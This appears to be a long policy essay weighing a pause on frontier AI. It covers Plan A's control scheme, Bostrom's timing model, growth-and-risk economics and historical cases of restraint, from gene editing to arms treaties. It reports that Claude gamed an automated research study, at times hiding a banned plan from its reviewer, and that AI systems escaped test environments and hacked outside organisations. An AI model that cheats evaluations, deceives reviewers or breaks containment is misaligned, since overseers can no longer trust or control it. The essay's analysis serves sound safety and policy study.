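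The study has major limitations, most of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only faults that people already know how to test for. More capable models may have new faults, or rare ones that seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test. Some may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, which would make it impossible to test hundreds of fixes in a weekend. Claude cheated in 39 of its 1,601 attempts. In most of these, it resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in others it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts partly because they had clear rules and fixed tests. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research could be dangerous where people have to judge the results themselves, because they could miss the AI's errors.

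So if a pause began today, safety researchers would have plenty of useful work, and AI could do a good deal of it. It is much less clear whether this would prepare anyone for superintelligence. The study also gives a reason for slowing down, which is that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because developers get quicker feedback on capability.

### Using expert-level AI, or understanding AI first

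Plan A is meant to avoid Belrose's problem by delaying the pause until expert-level AI can do the safety research. Kokotajlo thinks a billion such systems, thinking 100 times as fast as people and honestly trying to help, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years.

It is hard to know whether the AIs are honestly trying to help. The plan in *Introducing Plan A*, the Astral Codex Ten essay, relies at first on keeping them under control even if some have bad goals. Guards would search everyone who left the data centres, and connections would be so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers would also build a few AIs with bad goals to see what they tried. Once people trusted the systems somewhat more, they could give them harder alignment problems. These measures would not contain a superintelligence,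 so the plan depends on stopping before AI gets that far.

One commenter on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that anyone could stop at expert-level AI. With millions of such AIs at work, he would expect superintelligence within a few years. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

People who favour an earlier and longer stop want to understand AI before building anything so capable. Finke describes one such research programme, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. A trained AI is a huge collection of numbers that nobody fully understands. Researchers would extract from it an ordinary algorithm that does the same job, then prove mathematically that the algorithm meets certain safety requirements. This work could continue without larger models. But somebody would have to define the requirements precisely, and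 "don't harm people" is very hard to turn into mathematics.

According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using genetic engineering to produce a team of exceptionally intelligent humans who could guide the world through the transition to advanced AI. Even if the science worked tomorrow, those children would need about twenty years to grow up and learn the field, so a pause that relied on them would have to last at least that long.

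Relying on expert-level AI risks trusting a system that deceives its makers, but if people wait for human understanding instead, the pause could fail before they gain it. The choice depends largely on how dangerous expert-level AI would be, which nobody can test yet.

### Bostrom's case for a late and short pause

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence supports pausing late, for a different reason. He measures the cost of delay by the people alive today who would die while they waited. His figure of 40 remaining years means that about 1 in 40 people, or 2.5%, die each year. In a simplified version of his calculation, waiting another year is worthwhile when

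(this year's risk − next year's risk) / (1 − this year's risk) > 2.5%.

The left side is the percentage by which a year of safety research raises the chance of success. Suppose that launching superintelligence now would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that research cuts the risk by a fifth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, a gain of 20%, so waiting is clearly better. After seven years the risk is about 10%, and another year would raise the chance of success by only about 2.3%. On this measure, people should then launch. Very slow safety research also favours an early launch, since people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell.

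Bostrom instead expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists. Until then, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Afterward, they can test the real system and use it in their own work, so he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait several months or a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that developers do better if they base the length of the wait on safety test results.

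On these assumptions, a long pause in 2026 would come too early. Bostrom warns that people who thought an early pause had been pointless might refuse a later one that mattered more. But his plan depends on the leading company stopping just when its AI has become extremely valuable, and a rival six months behind might not wait. It also depends on people being able to study the AI safely before releasing it. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, pointed out that in July 2026 systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations.

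#### Who should count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for counting only people who are alive today and for treating a longer, healthier life as almost all that people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and says that Bostrom never mentions consent.

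Taking future generations into account makes the best wait much longer. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and dangers other than AI have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it each year. Replacing the 2.5% in the formula with 0.1% changes the best wait from seven years to about 21, by which time the risk from AI has fallen below 0.5%. The 0.1% is invented, and a lower figure would make the best wait even longer.

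Bostrom would probably not dispute this, since he argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety should come before speed. In an introductory note to the new paper, he says that he set aside an analysis based on extinction risk because of its length, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Häggström accepts that the paper states its limits openly, but fears policymakers will take its conclusions literally.

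Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone considered only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy 20-year-old could wait ten years at little risk.

### Can slower progress raise the total risk?

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024), an economics paper, gives another reason to worry about delay. It concludes that speeding up technological development usually lowers the chance that technology ever destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, even if the speedup makes each year more dangerous for a while.

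One reason is that people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a period carries a constant yearly risk h and lasts for T years, the chance of a catastrophe at some point is

1 − e^(−hT).

A risk of 0.5% a year for 100 years gives a total risk of 39%. If faster progress raised the yearly risk to 0.7% but shortened the period to 50 years, the total risk would fall to 30%. These numbers are only an illustration.

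The other reason is that wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety. A rich society gains less from buying more goods, and it has a better future to protect. In the model, the yearly risk rises as technology improves, then falls as people spend more on protection. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which explains Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, calls this a "pivot to safety". Faster growth makes it happen sooner. A revised version's summary, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in December 2025, concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

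Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for acceleration is a good one against stopping all technological progress, but a weaker one against pausing AI, because the acceleration they describe is "sector-neutral" and speeds up safe and dangerous technologies alike. A pause would slow one technology while the rest of the economy could keep growing, though the world would be exposed to dangers such as nuclear war for longer.

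The result also depends on where the danger comes from. If an existing model adds some risk every month, a pause means more months at that risk. But if most of the danger comes from building the next, more capable model, going faster doesn't avoid it, and rushing could make that step more dangerous. The two economists make exceptions for cases where acceleration itself adds a great deal of risk, or where government policy is bad enough. Anyone who thinks an AI race would lead to badly tested superintelligence would say both exceptions apply.

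The effect of wealth might also fail when countries fear each other. An online commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the paper, argued that a government might build dangerous technology to avoid being conquered, however rich its people were. The United States and the Soviet Union grew much richer during the 1950s and 1960s while building thousands of nuclear weapons.

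### A faster race if the agreement fails

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks Plan A could make a failed agreement much more dangerous. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. The plan halts software progress just before AI can rapidly improve itself, but lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

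Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power would make such an explosion of progress about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo more recently guessed that ten times the computing power would make it only three times as fast, which gives about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. A commenter on Davidson's essay doubts the shortest of these times, because a week-long experiment still takes a week however many chips are available.

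More parties could also join the race, because companies and countries that had been behind would gain the chips and methods to build superintelligence during the pause. Suppose that after the pause collapsed, each of them had an independent 10% chance of starting a reckless project. The chance of at least one such project would be 27% with three parties and 65% with ten.

Plan A addresses this by making the new computing power easy to destroy. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, where China could reach them, and China would put its own in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each country could destroy the other's data centres, returning both to roughly the computing power they started with. Kokotajlo describes this as a fail-safe that the plan could omit, at greater risk.

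Davidson doubts that it would work. The victim of a secret project might have only days to discover it and act, and by then the cheating country could have copied its improved AI somewhere safe. The victim's leaders might also hesitate for too long, knowing that if they attacked they would lose their own data centres. To stop the other country from quickly rebuilding, the victim would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, and by the late 2030s these could make up most of the economy.

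He would rather do the reverse, stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. The main drawback he sees is that smaller, cleverer systems might be harder to understand than large ones that reason in plain words. Davidson supports the basic idea of slowing down and leans towards starting with software, but he isn't sure which route is safer.

Other critics, such as Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, think the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that he had seriously misrepresented the proposal. The plan does let governments change the rules as they learn. But moving a country's data centres abroad would be hard to undo, so governments would have to get some of the largest decisions right early.

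### Who would gain power?

An agreement would require someone to decide who may train a powerful model, and that authority could itself become dangerous. Bostrom warns that governments might build strong controls to enforce a pause and then use them to rule in a more authoritarian way. They might also exempt military projects, which would move work on the most capable AI from companies that face some public criticism to secret programmes with more interest in weapons. An official who controlled both the licences and the exempt projects would have a large advantage over any political rival.

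But a race could concentrate power too. Kokotajlo argues that having several competing companies offers little protection if they are all in one country, because its government could take them over. Without an agreement, he expects AI to give the United States enormous power, which would do little to reassure a country such as India. Plan A would let companies in several countries catch up. The MIRI draft would do less to spread power, because the United States and China could each block any lasting change to its limits.

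Plan A would weaken the leading country's position. In Davidson's figures, the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the agreement to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. If the agreement then failed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would be much better placed to win a race. Davidson fears this could end in a single global dictatorship, though he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI taking over by more than it increases the risk of dictatorship.

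#### Research in the open

Publishing AI research could make abuses of power easier to notice. Kokotajlo gives the example of a chatbot with 100 million users that secretly promotes its owner's favourite candidate. Outsiders might discover this if they could see how the company trained the chatbot. They could also see whether a regulator was punishing one company for something it allowed another to do.

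Open research could also help with alignment. An essay by a METR researcher on Planned Obsolescence describes how little outside evaluators can learn today. For a recent report on AI risk, METR had to show that each question was obviously connected to AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Its staff could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people couldn't read, but couldn't ask for a detailed description of how the company had trained it. For months, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the answers. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

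Under Plan A, outsiders could look at almost everything except customers' data and the models' weights, and could run the same experiments as a company's own staff. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at spotting dangerous practices and would have a reason to report them. It would also be much easier to check whether a company followed a rule.

The same openness would help the rest of the world catch up. Companies would lose secrets worth a lot of money, and the United States would give up much of its lead. Davidson adds that companies would have to publish even the methods that governments then banned, so a country that left the agreement could use them all almost immediately. The METR researcher expects governments will probably settle for a more limited arrangement, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. In METR's first exercise of this kind, one employee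 spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and had to keep what he learned secret from his own manager.

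## Have states held back a technology before?

States and scientists have held back technologies many times, but no past case closely resembles a pause on frontier AI. Scientists have stopped risky experiments for months or a few years, with hardly any checks on compliance. Rival governments have kept limits on weapons for decades, mostly on weapons that each side could count from outside the other's territory. There is no clear example of rivals halting development of a technology that was already very profitable and that each wanted for its armed forces.

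### Pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that copied the DNA of animal viruses inside bacteria. The request had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories, but no violation came to light.

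The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared. Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and nobody was selling products made with recombinant DNA. The first such medicine, human insulin, went on sale in 1982.

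The American pause on gain-of-function research had more official backing. This research can make a virus more dangerous in order to study how it might evolve. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. This held up about 20 projects, but officials later allowed roughly half to proceed. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing risky proposals before funding them. Scientists still disagreed about whether the research was worth the danger. The government could enforce the pause by withholding its own money, but it could not stop research funded privately or by other countries this way.

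States have held back heritable gene editing for much longer without a worldwide treaty. This technique changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. Dozens of countries ban using it to create a baby, and since 2015 the US Congress has stopped regulators from considering applications to try it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. The authorities had not stopped him before the twins were born, but a Chinese court later jailed him for three years. After his announcement, leading scientists called for a global moratorium of about five years, which governments never adopted.

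Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses gene editing as an example of countries separately holding back a technology that might make them more competitive. The temptation to use it may be weaker than that suggests, because a government would wait decades for any advantage from edited children, and embryo screening already lets most couples avoid passing on a serious genetic disease.

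### A nuclear test pause that collapsed, and a ban that lasted

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. Each relied on its own seismographs and air samples, which could detect large explosions but might miss small ones underground. None of the three tested for almost three years, although France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960.

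At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a weapon within days. It set off more than 50 in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. Countries carried out 178 nuclear tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

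Weapons designers kept working during the testing pause, so they had a stock of designs ready to test when it ended. This resembles the danger of a compute overhang. The side that planned to restart also had an advantage over the side that had to react, as in Gan's model of an AI pause.

The treaty that the three countries signed in August 1963 has lasted much longer. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the countries could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Each country could check for the banned tests with its own instruments, and none of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. France tested there until 1974 and China until 1980.

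The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground testing, which made it easier to keep but limited what it achieved. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept developing weapons and carried out more than 1,000 further tests underground. An AI pause with a similar gap, such as an exemption for military projects, might last as long and do as little to reduce the main danger.

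The treaty came ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the superpowers nearly went to war. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on this period to argue for a new easing of tension between the superpowers based on AI arms control. The history suggests that bitter rivals can change course quickly, though they may need to come that close to disaster first.

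### Why rivals seldom agree to inspections

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear technology never took effect. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would also carry out inspections, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first.

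In December 1946, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council. The United States wanted inspections and controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have required one side to trust the other while vulnerable. An AI agreement would face a similar problem if the country that was behind had to open its data centres while the leader kept its best models.

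A state could in principle prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere, so fear of cheating can't fully explain such failures. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country win a war. A deal must reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable, and often no level of inspection does both.

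They set this out in a model where one state might arm in secret and the other watches with its own spies and satellites. Leaving out a small discount for rewards that come later, a deal without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and S is the total the two sides save through the deal, which limits the reward they can offer for compliance. The left side is the reward the cheat would lose, since in the model everyone notices once arming has succeeded. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

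Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 0.1. The chance of detection must then be at least one in three. If secret arming were twice as likely to succeed in each period, the required chance of detection would rise to about 88%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a technology that can produce a sudden breakthrough needs much closer monitoring than one that advances slowly.

#### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

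The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the large warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It had no inspections, but battleships suited such a deal because they were huge and took years to build. Coe and Vaynman found that naval officials were confident their spies and newspapers would notice a secret battleship. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

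The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft. A factory making passenger planes could switch to bombers, so enforcing a limit would have required inspectors inside factories. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

Iraq in the 1990s shows how the same problem can make an honest state look guilty. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed United Nations inspectors even after it had ended its banned weapons programmes. The inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived and question staff from the office that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman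 think this contributed to the 2003 war. A government that kept foreign auditors out of an AI data centre might likewise be protecting military secrets rather than hiding a forbidden training run.

Better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. When the superpowers began negotiating a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but eventually decided that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access, and inspectors at a Soviet factory could use a sensor that recognised a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

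New leaders may have mattered as much as new methods, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political changes inside a country can make its rivals willing to risk an agreement. If she is right, a chance for an AI pause could appear suddenly, and it would help governments to have workable inspection methods ready.

### Twenty years of cheating on a biological weapons ban

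The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The United States had renounced its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and thought biological ones were of little military use.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation but did not understand the size of the programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992, after about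 two decades of cheating.

The convention has no end date, and Finke notes that no country has used its withdrawal clause. A treaty's survival is therefore weak evidence that its members obey it. Countries later negotiated over adding inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would expose company and defence secrets without catching cheats.

The convention may still have discouraged countries that would otherwise have built these weapons. But it is a worrying model for AI, because the forbidden work looked like ordinary research and fitted inside ordinary buildings, and thousands of people kept it secret.

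### Ozone: harmful products that companies could replace

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Two chemists had warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments first agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs, then to end it. Industrial countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

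Countries report the gases they make and trade, and scientists can also measure those gases in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Members also restricted trade with non-members and paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes.

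Companies such as DuPont could sell other chemicals in place of the ozone-depleting ones, so they had much less reason to fight the ban. Ozone loss was also slow enough that governments could spend two years studying the problem under an earlier convention before they limited anything. Finke borrows part of this two-stage design for AI, but he would impose limits from the start because AI develops quickly.

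### How long do deals between rivals last?

People often cite two nuclear agreements when they ask how long an AI pause could last. The United States signed the first START treaty with the Soviet Union, and it was in force with Russia from 1994 to 2009. New START followed in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and it expired in February 2026. Apart from a 14-month gap, the two treaties limited the rivals' arsenals for more than thirty years.

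Verification did not last as long. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. By then the countries had abandoned several other arms treaties, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The great powers show little interest in new ones, according to War on the Rocks (2026).

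The 2015 Iran nuclear deal lasted a much shorter time. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and to keep its enriched uranium far below weapons grade. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many sanctions. International inspectors had continuous access to the main sites.

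The limits on Iran's nuclear program took effect in January 2016, and inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The United States left the deal in May 2018 because President Trump considered it too weak, and Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. Verification had given each side accurate information about the other, but it could not stop a new American president from wanting different terms. A ten-year AI pause would have to last through at least two American presidential elections.

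The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union may be the closest example of a long limit on a technology still under development. It restricted defences against long-range missiles and lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build such defences. But the treaty allowed some research, and restraint was easier because, for most of that time, neither country could build a defence that would stop a large attack.

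### Valuable technologies that people left alone

States have also held back technologies without treaties. Grace thinks people overestimate how hard it is to resist economic pressure. She observes that from the 1970s to the 2000s the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her other examples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

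She also argues that widespread restraint can arise without a world agreement. People may avoid something because it would damage their reputation or harm them. If an AI system were likely to destroy its makers, a well-informed company would have no economic reason to build it. This argument depends on companies and governments believing the system is dangerous, and on none of them thinking that it alone could avoid the danger.

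In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts has looked only for cases in which somebody expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would not directly affect them. The group has investigated three cases in detail.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
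| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year in some countries | Public opposition, political decisions and costly safety rules |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards and medical norms |

The figures come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. They measure the benefit to everyone, which may be far more than any one company or government could have captured. A vaccine maker, for instance, would not have received most of the economic benefit of ending the pandemic a month earlier. The group's summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

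It also describes how restraint can sustain itself. Because rules kept companies from building nuclear plants, the companies did not learn to build them more cheaply, and the plants remained unattractive. Regulators had reason to be cautious because people would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for allowing something useful. But restraint can also break down quickly. In 2006 a prominent scientist broke the taboo on research into artificially cooling the planet, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

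#### Forgotten successes and bad ideas

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that history books make restraint look rarer than it is, because people remember terrible new weapons and broken treaties better than weapons that nobody built. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need further investigation.

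Selection can also mislead in the opposite direction, because some technologies on such lists were too expensive or, like nuclear-powered aircraft, worked badly. Others were stopped by bureaucratic infighting. For example, a Soviet government committee did not approve a proposed national computer network, an early version of the internet. This shows that officials can stop a technology, but not that they will do so for safety reasons. Governments that gave up nuclear weapons programmes often had an ally whose weapons protected them.

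Maas warns against dismissing every case this way, because people may decide afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But nobody has made a matching list of dangerous technologies that states pursued despite the risks. The 160 cases therefore show that restraint happens, but not how common it is when the incentives to proceed are strong.

### Does AI resemble these cases?

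Five features help to explain why some restraints held. The table compares frontier AI with four cases that differ widely on them.

| Case | Commercial value at the time | Main parties | Visible violations? | Agreement about the danger | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Very little | A small group of laboratories | Rarely | Enough for a short pause | Safer experiments |
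| Tests above ground, 1963 | Almost none | Three governments | Yes | Broad concern about fallout | Underground tests |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Little for weapons, more for related research | Many governments | Rarely | Broad | Nuclear weapons, for a few states |
| CFCs, 1987 | A few billion dollars a year | A few dozen producers | Yes, but slowly | Strong after the ozone hole | Other chemicals |
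| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very high | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Large sites, but not small ones or research | Disputed | Existing and specialised AI, in part |

AI differs from the earlier cases most in its commercial value. The biologists at Asilomar risked losing some time and perhaps some prizes, whereas a pause on frontier AI could cost developers and chipmakers many billions of dollars. AI companies can also keep a much larger share of the value they create than the builder of a nuclear plant can keep of the value of cleaner air. Maas adds that some abandoned technologies offered no profit until a long and uncertain project was complete. AI developers can sell each improved model along the way.

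Few companies develop frontier AI or make the chips for it, so AI is easier to restrain, at least at first. The superpowers could control atmospheric nuclear testing between themselves even though France and China refused to join their agreement, but a few countries outside an AI agreement might do more harm. Most past technologies did damage roughly in proportion to how much people used them, while AI Impacts points out that a single AI system might threaten the whole world. A rule that stopped 95% of dangerous projects could therefore still fail for superintelligence, even though it would be a great success for nuclear safety.

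The visibility of violations is harder to judge. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology runs through the armed forces and the economy. States almost never reached agreements when the uses looked alike and the technology was widespread, as with cyber weapons, because inspectors would have needed to see too much. States accepted inspections of civilian nuclear plants, where the two uses also look alike, because nuclear technology is fairly isolated and a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe group AI with cyber weapons and suggest that states regulate its use instead.

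This argument is stronger against a ban on military AI than against a pause on all large training runs. An inspector enforcing a pause would not need to know whether a model was for a hospital or an army. But the inspector would still need to tell training from ordinary use on computers that hold military and commercial secrets, so inspections could still expose those secrets.

Agreement about a technology's danger did the most to help states hold it back when people could measure the harm. Scientists found radioactive fallout in children's teeth, and they found a hole in the ozone layer. Nobody can measure the chance that superintelligence would escape control, and experts' estimates differ widely. An accident might change opinions, though not always usefully. AI Impacts thinks the Chernobyl disaster was a good argument for safer reactors, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish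 nuclear power.

Most proposals for a pause would still allow existing models and specialised systems, so people would have substitutes for some of what they want from AI. That might make a pause more bearable for customers. It would help less with a government that wanted superintelligence to be stronger than its rivals, because no permitted system would give it the same advantage.

### Short moratoria and long bans

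Short scientific pauses have worked without much inspection when few people could do the work, the delay did them little harm and they could expect it to end soon. AI researchers might accept a break of several months under those conditions, especially to study a specific new danger. But their employers would lose far more than a university laboratory did in 1974, so a voluntary pause would probably need the backing of governments or major customers.

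Rival states have kept limits on a technology for fourteen to thirty years or more when each side could check the other and still had something it could build. Limits with weak checks have done much worse. The nuclear test pause lasted less than three years, and Soviet scientists broke the ban on biological weapons almost from the start. A ten-year pause on frontier AI would therefore need better checks than the biological weapons ban and more lasting political support than the Iran deal. It would also have to restrict research, which nuclear arms treaties mostly allowed.

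## Are governments and companies willing to pause now?

AI companies showed in 2026 that they would pause some training for days or weeks to fix a security problem. But by late November, no leading company had promised to pause for longer on its own, and neither the United States nor China had offered to limit AI development. Many people who build frontier AI now say publicly that its development may need to slow down, but they mostly want governments to arrange the slowdown, which President Trump says he won't do.

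### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 was released, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signers asked companies for a six-month pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he described this as its existing plan and not as a response to the letter. No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

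In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, soon counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them a bipartisan coalition. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

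The 2025 request would leave today's products alone, which makes it easier to support than a stop to all large training runs. But it has no end date, so it is closer to a halt than to a pause. It also doesn't specify which training runs would count as developing superintelligence. The MIRI draft treaty includes a compute limit meant to settle that question, but a government that liked the request might still reject the limit.

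### Companies that want to slow down together

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the leading companies are usually close together, so Anthropic could rarely be sure of having a significant lead.

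On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signers, whose number soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that the world lacks such tools today. Fortune (2026) called the statement careful and slightly vague.

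The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signers did not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed their request, also reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a call to prepare for coordination later, so someone who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could have signed the letter.

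Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies ask for help instead of slowing down by themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would rather all sides held back than none, but each side gains by not holding back, whatever the others do. A company that keeps going takes the lead if its rivals slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. So an executive can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to start one. A signature is also easy to give, so it is weak evidence of what a company would accept once an agreement began to cost it money.

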